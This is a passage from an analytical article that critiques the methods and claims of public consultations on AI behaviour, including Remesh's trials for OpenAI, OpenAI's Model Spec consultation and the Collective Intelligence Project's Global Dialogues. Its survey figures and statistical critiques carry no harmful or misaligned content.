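The team also had GPT-4 compare each clause with each provision of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. It rated 13% of the pairs as consistent for medical advice, 27% for wars and 15% for vaccines. It rated the rest as unrelated and found no conflicts. This is weak evidence, partly because a high share of unrelated pairs was certain: a rule about first aid, for example, has nothing to do with most human rights. The paper also reports no check of the ratings by human rights lawyers and no test of whether GPT-4 would notice a planted conflict. GPT-4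 had also drafted the original clauses. The Declaration protects the right to seek and receive information, so a lawyer might at least have wanted to discuss the war guidelines, under which an AI should avoid information from social media and keep accounts of atrocities abstract.

### Support among people who worry about AI

The people who voted were much keener on AI than other Americans. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* puts the share of US adults who were more concerned than excited about AI in 2023 at 52%. In the medical trial it was 26%. This matters because support for the guidelines depended heavily on how people felt about AI:

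| View of AI | Share of medical sample | Share of US adults, 2023 | Support for medical guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| More excited than concerned | 31% | 10% | 87% |
| Equally excited and concerned | 43% | 36% | 78% |
| More concerned than excited | 26% | 52% | 54% |

To correct for the difference, each group's support can count in proportion to its share of the public. The Pew shares add up to 98%, as a few people did not answer, so the estimate is

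(10 × 87 + 36 × 78 + 52 × 54) / 98 ≈ 66%

Support falls from 75% to about 66%. Konya and colleagues similarly say in their appendix that true support could be as much as 10% lower. Attitudes have changed little since. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026 and found that 9% were more excited than concerned, 37% were equally excited and concerned, and 52% were more concerned than excited, which again gives 66% support.

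The estimate assumes that Pew's survey was accurate, that opinion had not changed between the survey and the trial, and that both sets of respondents understood the question in the same way. It also assumes that attitude to AI is the only difference worth correcting, but the sample had too many people with only a high school education and too many without a religion. Both groups liked the medical guidelines less than others did, and correcting for either one alone would raise the 75% by about 1.5 percentage points. The assumption that worried people on Prolific think like worried people elsewhere is harder to defend. People who sign up for online studies and agree to spend a session on AI policy may be less hostile than people with the same worries who would never do so, in which case even 66% is too high.

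The medical guidelines still have majority support, because 54% of the worried group supported them. The claim of support across divides is harder to defend. The 70% in the results table is the lowest figure among the groups the team chose to compare, but the team did not divide people by attitude to AI. If it had, the lowest figure would have been 54%. Attitude to AI seems at least as relevant to rules about AI as age or religion. The paper breaks down support by attitude only for medical advice, but the other two samples leaned the same way by about as much.

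OpenAI said in its review of the grants that online recruits tended to be optimistic about AI. It also reported that every session on Remesh included a small group who thought it wrong to restrict an AI assistant's answers at all, and who lost to the majority each time. Bridging agreement does not help such people, because they are a small minority in every demographic group. Remesh left the sampling problem out of its publicity. In *The Future of Policy Making*, an article on the company's blog, Noesi (2024) asked whether the guidelines reflected the public's will and answered with "a resounding YES". Noesi also wrote that over 1,500 people took part in each dialogue, but the three dialogues on a topic had 1,500 to 1,600 participants in total.

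### Whether people deliberated

OpenAI had asked for deliberation, which it described as a process that helps people understand each other's views and reconsider their own. Konya and colleagues tested for this by asking some questions twice. Before and after the first two dialogues, they asked whether the public has useful insights for guiding how AI assistants answer difficult questions, and the share who said yes rose every time. In the third dialogue, they asked people whether they supported the guidelines, had them rate each clause, and asked again. Support also rose every time.

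The paper calls this "basic evidence" of changed views, which is about right. There was no control group, so the same rise might have appeared among people who only read the educational material or who guessed what the organisers hoped to hear. The first question also measures faith in the public, not opinions about medical advice or war, so a person's answer could rise without their having reconsidered anything about the topic. Between the two votes on the second question, people rated clauses but did not discuss them with anyone, so that rise is better evidence of the effect of reading the text closely than of hearing other people's reasons.

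Across all the dialogues, 87% of participants tended to find the experience enjoyable or meaningful, and 75% tended to trust the process to produce a policy that reflected informed public consensus. Trust was lowest (69%) in the first dialogue, where participants had the most influence on the guidelines' content, and highest (82%) in the last, where they voted on a finished text. Different people answered at different stages, so the gap may only mean that people trust a process more easily after seeing what it produces.

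Participants had little time to learn about a subject such as the laws of war. Konya, Turan and colleagues say that a typical Remesh dialogue lasts around an hour and includes about 30 open questions, which leaves less than two minutes for each once polls and messages are counted. The OpenAI trials were probably shorter on average. The team paid $12 to $15 an hour and spent $6 to $8 per recruit, and about 90% of recruits finished. Even at $12 an hour, that covers about 45 minutes per person for medical advice and 35 minutes for the other topics. The average includes the large final vote, so people in the first dialogue may well have stayed longer. Konya and colleagues accept that the method only suits issues that the public can pick up quickly. Everyone also got the same material, whatever they already knew.

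Revel and Pénigaud group Remesh with Polis and Community Notes as tools whose users engage only minimally with others' views, by voting on them. They contrast it with deliberative polling, devised by the political scientist James Fishkin. A deliberative poll surveys a representative sample, gives people balanced information and time to argue in small groups, and surveys them again. Participants in a Remesh dialogue can't argue with each other. They can vote against a bad argument but can't reply to it, so its author doesn't find out what was wrong with it.

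Konya and colleagues acknowledge that people on the platform do not interact directly or get to know one another, but say this is by design and reduces bias. The claim has some merit, because confident speakers talk more in a room and others may hide an unpopular opinion, whereas each answer on Remesh appears without a name or a tone of voice. People also see far more views than they would in a small group. Each trial collected nearly 100,000 votes, or about 60 per recruit, while someone in a group of four hears three other people.

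Participants lose the chance to ask what somebody meant, to answer an objection, and to build enough trust to make a concession. That loss would be serious among Israelis and Palestinians, who have to live with the people on the other side. It matters less for a rule about whether a chatbot should link to its sources, but exchanging reasons could improve even that rule, and the process gives participants few chances to do so. The team recruited new people for the second dialogue, so those who proposed ideas in the first did not come back to see what experts had made of them.

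Other designs keep more of the back-and-forth of conversation. The Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers tested in small groups, drafts a statement from people's written opinions and revises it after they criticise it, though they never talk to each other. Another of OpenAI's grant teams, Common Ground, put people into video calls of three or four with a chatbot as facilitator. Moats and Ganguly (2024), in *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?*, report that the chatbot could be clumsy but that most participants seemed to enjoy the calls and said they had learned from them. Software can therefore help run many small conversations at once, so organisers who want many participants do not have to give up talk altogether.

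The Remesh trials included some deliberation by OpenAI's loose definition, but none by Fishkin's standard. The deliberation OpenAI would count took place mainly in the first two dialogues, with 500 to 600 people per topic. The other 1,000 people in each run read a document and voted on it, which is closer to a well-informed opinion poll.

### Objections to the programme

Moats and Ganguly interviewed people from several of the teams, though not from Remesh's. They question the programme's preference for general principles that win broad agreement. According to one team, OpenAI wanted statements about what an AI should or should not do, and most of the projects produced those instead of asking people what problems they had with AI. This criticism applies only partly to the Remesh trials, since the open questions in the first dialogue let participants reject the whole idea, and the second dialogue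 asked what worried them about the draft. In the vaccine trial, one participant wrote that the AI should stay away from the subject and leave it to professionals. That answer had an estimated 55% agreement, but the final guidelines contain no such rule.

General principles are also hard to apply. Under the medical guidelines, an assistant should not give treatment advice in reply to general medical questions, but should suggest first aid for minor injuries and symptoms, with no clear boundary between the two. Konya and colleagues concede that a policy ready for use would need tighter definitions and better handling of borderline cases. A University of Washington team with another of the grants instead asked people to choose between an AI's possible responses to specific situations, such as a question about a guest who refuses to leave an apartment. Such cases show how a rule works in practice,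 but a great many are needed to cover a subject.

The most common complaint was that OpenAI kept all the power. Moats and Ganguly cite Marci Harris of the civic technology group POPVOX, who said that such exercises are merely "market research" if nothing is at stake. *Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short*, an essay linked to the Odyssean Institute, objects that the grants were purely advisory. The institute promotes its own process, so it has an interest in criticising others, but OpenAI's terms confirm this point. The company had been open about it, and had described the grants as a complement to government regulation, not a substitute.

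Moats and Ganguly found that most of the teams they spoke to were happy with the programme and that OpenAI had not tried to steer their work. Many also had the impression that the company was not very interested in the results, and some suspected that it already had a plan. In January 2024 OpenAI set up a team to build public input into its models. Tyna Eloundou, one of its first two members, admitted in VentureBeat's *Is OpenAI's moonshot to integrate democracy into AI tech more than PR?* that many people would call the goal a "moonshot".

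## Use in AI governance since 2024

### OpenAI and the Model Spec

In January 2024 OpenAI said that its new Collective Alignment team would build a system for feeding public input into its models and would run pilots with the grant teams' prototypes. The teams had found that opinions often shift, sometimes from one day to the next, so the results of a single consultation may soon be out of date. Participants in the Remesh trials had asked for regular revision, and a clause saying that the policy should be updated as AI and people's understanding of it change won 85% support on average. OpenAI concluded from those trials that the public can trust a process in which AI does some of the drafting, as long as experts select the clauses or people vote on the result.

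Konya later spoke at OpenAI's *Collective Alignment* event, where a product manager from the company presented the new team's work. But there is no public evidence that any of the three guidelines, or any clause from them, reached a model or a company policy. OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, in 2024, late enough to have included them. Similar wording would be weak evidence of influence, because the company could have written a rule about consulting a doctor on its own.

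OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), which does not mention Remesh, describes the team's own large consultation of August 2025. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, a third of them in the United States, and all had to be able to read English. Each person saw five to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

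The 80% agreement is weaker support for the Spec than it seems. OpenAI acknowledges that the model had earlier training on data about human preferences, so it might have agreed with people regardless of what the Spec contained. OpenAI gives no figure for the same model without the Spec, which would show how much of the agreement came from the document.

OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into amendments. In one, a model proposed changes and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote the proposals. The researcher noticed that people would want an AI to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed. Staff then weighed the proposals against safety policy and product plans, adopted some, and deferred or rejected others.

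Participants never saw the proposed amendments, whereas about 1,000 people voted on each finished guideline in the Remesh trials. But OpenAI asked about specific answers to specific prompts, which avoids the vagueness that made the 2023 guidelines hard to apply. It also committed to changing a document it uses in training. The public has the least influence over the strictest rules, because OpenAI said it was less likely to adopt changes to rules with higher authority, which users cannot override. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), staff from across the company approve every update.

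### Global Dialogues

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) has made much heavier use of Remesh. In 2023 and 2024 it ran "alignment assemblies", public consultations for which OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute were "committed audiences", meaning they promised to take the public's views into account. CIP publicly launched a successor, a recurring consultation about AI with people around the world, at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. CIP's *Global Dialogues* invites other organisations to make the same promise for this consultation. CIP writes the questions and analyses the answers, Remesh provides the platform, and Prolific recruits the participants.

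*How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development* (Banks, 2025), a case study published by Prolific, describes how Prolific recruits participants. It divides about 1,000 places among world regions in proportion to their population. Where Prolific has many members, it also sets quotas by country and sex. Elsewhere, places are first come, first served within each region, so a region can fill its share even if most of its participants live in one or two countries.

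CIP has the questions translated into seven languages, first by machine and then by people. Sessions last around 30 minutes. The platform translates each answer so that speakers of the other languages can vote on it. A round takes one or two weeks, from writing the questions to getting the first results.

Banks describes the sessions as live, but also says that Prolific monitors completions, advertises again in regions that are behind, and reports to CIP twice a week. This suggests that people take part at different times. If so, they probably see little of what the group thinks, as in other asynchronous sessions on Remesh. CIP says that the dialogues capture considered judgements, formed after exposure to disagreement and collective reasoning. Half an hour of answering and voting, perhaps without seeing the results, gives people little opportunity to form such judgements.

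### Round nine

The ninth round, on AI in democracy, had 1,103 participants from 69 countries. The Collective Intelligence Project first held an assembly of people who work on AI and democracy, and they helped shape the questions. Participants took polls, answered open questions, and voted on one another's answers to those questions.

| Finding | Share | People who answered | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
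| More likely to take part in a community decision if an AI sent a report on how it would affect their household | 77.2% | 1,033 | Poll |
| Would most like an AI that helps them understand the issues while they decide | 49.7% | Not given | Poll |
| Would most like an AI to decide on their behalf | 3.7% | Not given | Poll |
| Would let an AI represent their arguments at a meeting | 26.6% | 1,007 | Poll |
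| AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives | 36.6% | Not given | Poll |
| Humans should decide because humans are the ones affected | At least 45% in every group | Not given | Votes on an answer |
| "I need information to ensure my decision is reasonable before I participate" | At least 50% in every group | Not given | Votes on an answer |

The first five figures are simple counts, while the last two measure bridging agreement and almost certainly include inferred votes. The statement about information also came from a narrower question, put to people who had said a report would make them more likely to take part. CIP calls the statement about humans deciding one of the most broadly endorsed explanations, but "at least 45%" suggests that it fell short of a majority in at least one group.

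Answers depended heavily on how the question was asked, and could be quoted selectively to argue that the public is or isn't ready to be governed by AI. More than a third of participants agreed that AI could decide better than their representatives, but hardly anyone chose to have an AI decide when the alternatives included an AI that only explains. Even when asked to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans, 70.6% said it should never set a criminal sentence, and 65.8% said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under.

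### The 58% and the 28%

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI*, a review of its work in 2025, reports that 58% of participants agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than local elected representatives, and that 28% thought an AI should overrule existing rules or authorities when its calculations indicate a better result. Both figures appear to be poll results, but the review doesn't give the exact wording of the questions or the number of respondents.

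The 58% figure is probably a mistake. Agnew, CIP's research director, puts the share who think AI could make better decisions than their government representatives at 37%. The article *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* gives nearly 38% for the fourth round, which had 1,052 participants in 68 countries. In round nine it was 36.6%. Banks reports that 58% of people trust their AI chatbots, compared with 30% who trust their elected representatives. CIP seems to have reported this trust figure as the answer to the question about decisions.

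The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* gives a third version, in which 58% trust chatbots *more than* their elected representatives. This does not follow from the two trust figures either. If 58% trust chatbots and 30% trust their representatives, the share who trust chatbots but not their representatives could be anywhere from 28% to 58%, depending on how many trust both. CIP could check the claim by comparing each person's two answers, but the index does not mention such a comparison.

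The trust question measures trust in general, so it does not distinguish between trusting a chatbot to give a recipe and trusting a politician to run a hospital. Agnew's figures do show that people distinguish AI chatbots from the companies that make them, since 56.6% trusted AI chatbots but only 34.6% trusted AI companies.

The 28% cannot be checked against any other published figure, but it is at least consistent with round nine, in which about two-thirds of participants ruled out letting an AI decide the rules everyone lives under.

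### How many people, and how representative

CIP reported in its review that its six dialogues in 2025 involved over 10,000 people, an average of nearly 1,700 each. Prolific describes about 1,000 per round, and the detailed counts support that figure. *The Global Representativeness Index* (Hadfield and Konya, 2026) lists between 971 and 1,280 participants in each of the first seven rounds, 7,522 in all. Hadfield works for CIP and Konya for Remesh. Round three took place in March 2025, so the six dialogues of that year were most likely rounds two to seven, which had 6,242 participants. CIP gives the figure as "more than 6,000" in its own index.

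CIP does not explain the larger number, which may include people who started a session and dropped out, or participants in other projects. Adding the roughly 1,000 Americans CIP consulted on political bias in AI to the total for all seven rounds still gives only about 8,500. The same Prolific member may have joined more than one round, so the number of different people could be lower than 6,242.

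Whether 1,000 people can stand for the world depends on who they are. Hadfield and Konya measure this with an index that compares the sample with the world's population:

GRI = 1 − ½ Σ |p_i − q_i|

Here p_i is group i's share of the sample, and q_i is its share of the population. If 60% of people live in towns and 40% in the countryside, but 80% of a sample comes from towns, the two differences are 0.2 each, half their sum is 0.2, and the score is 0.8. To match the population, one-fifth of the sample would have to be switched from town residents to people from the countryside.

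Over seven rounds, Global Dialogues scored an average of 0.99 for gender and 0.83 for continent, but 0.60 for country. It scored 0.34 for country, gender and age combined, but that combination produces 2,699 groups, so even an ideal sample of 1,000 people would score only 0.79. Country combined with urban or rural residence is a fairer test, since a sample of 1,000 could score 0.95. Global Dialogues scored 0.42 on it, mainly because it had too few rural participants.

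Analysts can give more weight to participants from underrepresented groups, but the results then depend heavily on a few people's answers. Hadfield and Konya calculate that, after weighting by country, gender and age, a round of about 1,075 people is only as precise as a random sample of 189. For a result near 50%, weighting raises the margin of error from about 3 percentage points to about 7.

The figure of 189 may be too low. By the paper's own numbers, weighting alone would leave the equivalent of about 360 people and a margin of about 5 points. The formula then multiplies the 360 by the share of participants who belong to a group with known population figures. To produce 189, that share must be only a little over half, which is odd because the United Nations figures cover nearly every country. If nearly half the participants matched no group, the score of 0.34 may partly reflect how the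 data were coded, because each unmatched person lowers it.

Either margin of error is too large to support some of the Collective Intelligence Project's claims about trends. *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, for example, says that the share of people who agreed that AI could make better decisions than their government representatives rose slightly from round to round across three rounds. A rise of a percentage point or two between different samples could easily be chance.

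CIP calls Global Dialogues the world's most representative signal of what people want from AI. It scores higher on the index than the World Values Survey, a large academic survey that scores 0.20 for country, gender and age because each round covers fewer countries. But the World Values Survey interviews far more people and selects them by random methods. After weighting, one round is equivalent to about 5,700 random respondents. Afrobarometer, which covers 39 African countries, scores 0.53 against the population of those countries and is equivalent to about 16,000.

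None of these scores measures whether participants think like other people of the same age, sex and country. That is the more serious doubt about a paid online panel, especially on the subject of AI. Prolific's American recruits in 2023 were much keener on AI than the public, despite the census quotas. Global Dialogues may have the same bias on a larger scale, and people who earn money from online studies are a poor sample for estimating how many people trust a chatbot.

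CIP accepts much of this in its report on round nine. It says the dialogue is not a nationally representative poll, that only people with reliable internet access can join, and that participants tend to be young, urban and used to digital tools. Two-thirds were under 35. CIP responds that it wants an overview of opinion across regions, not precise figures for each country, and that it publishes the representativeness scores for every round. This is a reasonable defence of the method, but the index still describes its participants as "a representative sample of the globe" and reports what "people" think without the same warning.

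### Who uses the results

CIP says that Meta, the AI company Cohere, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, and the UK and US AI safety institutes used the findings to test their assumptions and decide what to evaluate. It adds that governments in Asia, Europe and Africa drew on them in advisory reports and procurement plans. CIP does not name any report, test or decision that these bodies changed, so these claims are hard to check.

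Some of the working relationships are well documented. The UK institute and CIP jointly studied how chatbots affect political knowledge. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, presented Global Dialogues at the Paris summit and has represented CIP at another event, so Taiwanese interest is not entirely independent of CIP. OpenAI hosted the results of a competition to build things with the data, and one of its researchers served as moderator and another as a judge. None of this is evidence that the dialogues changed a model or a policy.

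The competition shows that outsiders can use the data. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues Challenge*, more than 500 people from 30 countries took part. The overall winner was a detective game that teaches children how views of AI differ between cultures, and the honourable mentions included a benchmark of how people think others see the threat from AI. Journalists and commentators have also used the findings in *Time* and in a *New York Times* opinion piece, so a mislabelled percentage can reach many readers.

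CIP's own main technical use of the Global Dialogues data is to evaluate "digital twins", AI models that simulate how a person or group would answer. In the test, which runs on CIP's model evaluation platform, Weval, a model predicts the answers of particular demographic groups, and its predictions are compared with what participants said. This is worth testing because companies that replace survey participants with simulations need to know whom the simulations misrepresent.

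There may be too little data for this evaluation, however. A round with 1,052 people from 68 countries averages about 15 per country, and a percentage based on 15 people has a margin of error of about 25 points, so a model could predict a country's opinion correctly and still score badly. Combining rounds would help with questions that CIP repeats. Vote totals for open answers can also be missing. Agnew, for example, reports that 49 participants agreed with the answer "It started slowly changing its tone" to a question about what had made an AI seem conscious or understanding, but does not say how many people voted on it. If the evaluation filled the gaps with inferred votes, it would be testing one model against another's estimates.

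For 2026, CIP planned to add an annual Global Trust and Expectations Index and panels that would question the same people repeatedly. An index appeared as the *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, with sections on how people use AI, how far they trust it and where they think it is heading. There is no public sign of the panels, and the report on round nine does not mention them. The panels would be more valuable than the index because they would show whether individuals change their minds. At present, a change between rounds may only mean that different people answered.

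### Who asks and who has to listen

In a reader comment on CIP's review, Brian Charlebois objected that the organisers choose the topics, select the participants and run the sessions. He was promoting a rival project, an open database in which anyone could record any opinion, but his point about topics is sound. In round nine, CIP asked where people wanted AI in democracy, then sorted the answers into "surrender" and "empowerment", labels that clearly imply the second is better.

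CIP invites research labs, AI companies, governments and civil society groups to add questions to a round, and it publishes the data so that anyone can analyse them differently. This spreads control among organisations but gives none to participants, who can object to a question in an open answer but cannot add another. An open database of questions would not solve this problem, because the people with the strongest views would fill it. It would be better to use one round to ask participants what the next should cover.

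The other objection, that nobody has to act on the results, applies to Global Dialogues as it did to OpenAI's grants. A committed audience promises only to take the public's views into account, which an organisation can do without changing anything. A stronger promise would be to publish a response to each main finding, with reasons for any rejection. OpenAI did part of this in 2025, when it reported that it had adopted some changes to its Model Spec and rejected others.

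CIP's goal is that by 2027 several governments and AI labs will routinely use public input when deciding whether to release or buy a model. In round nine, however, 48.7% of its participants said that a main obstacle to having a say in community decisions was that their view would not change anything.
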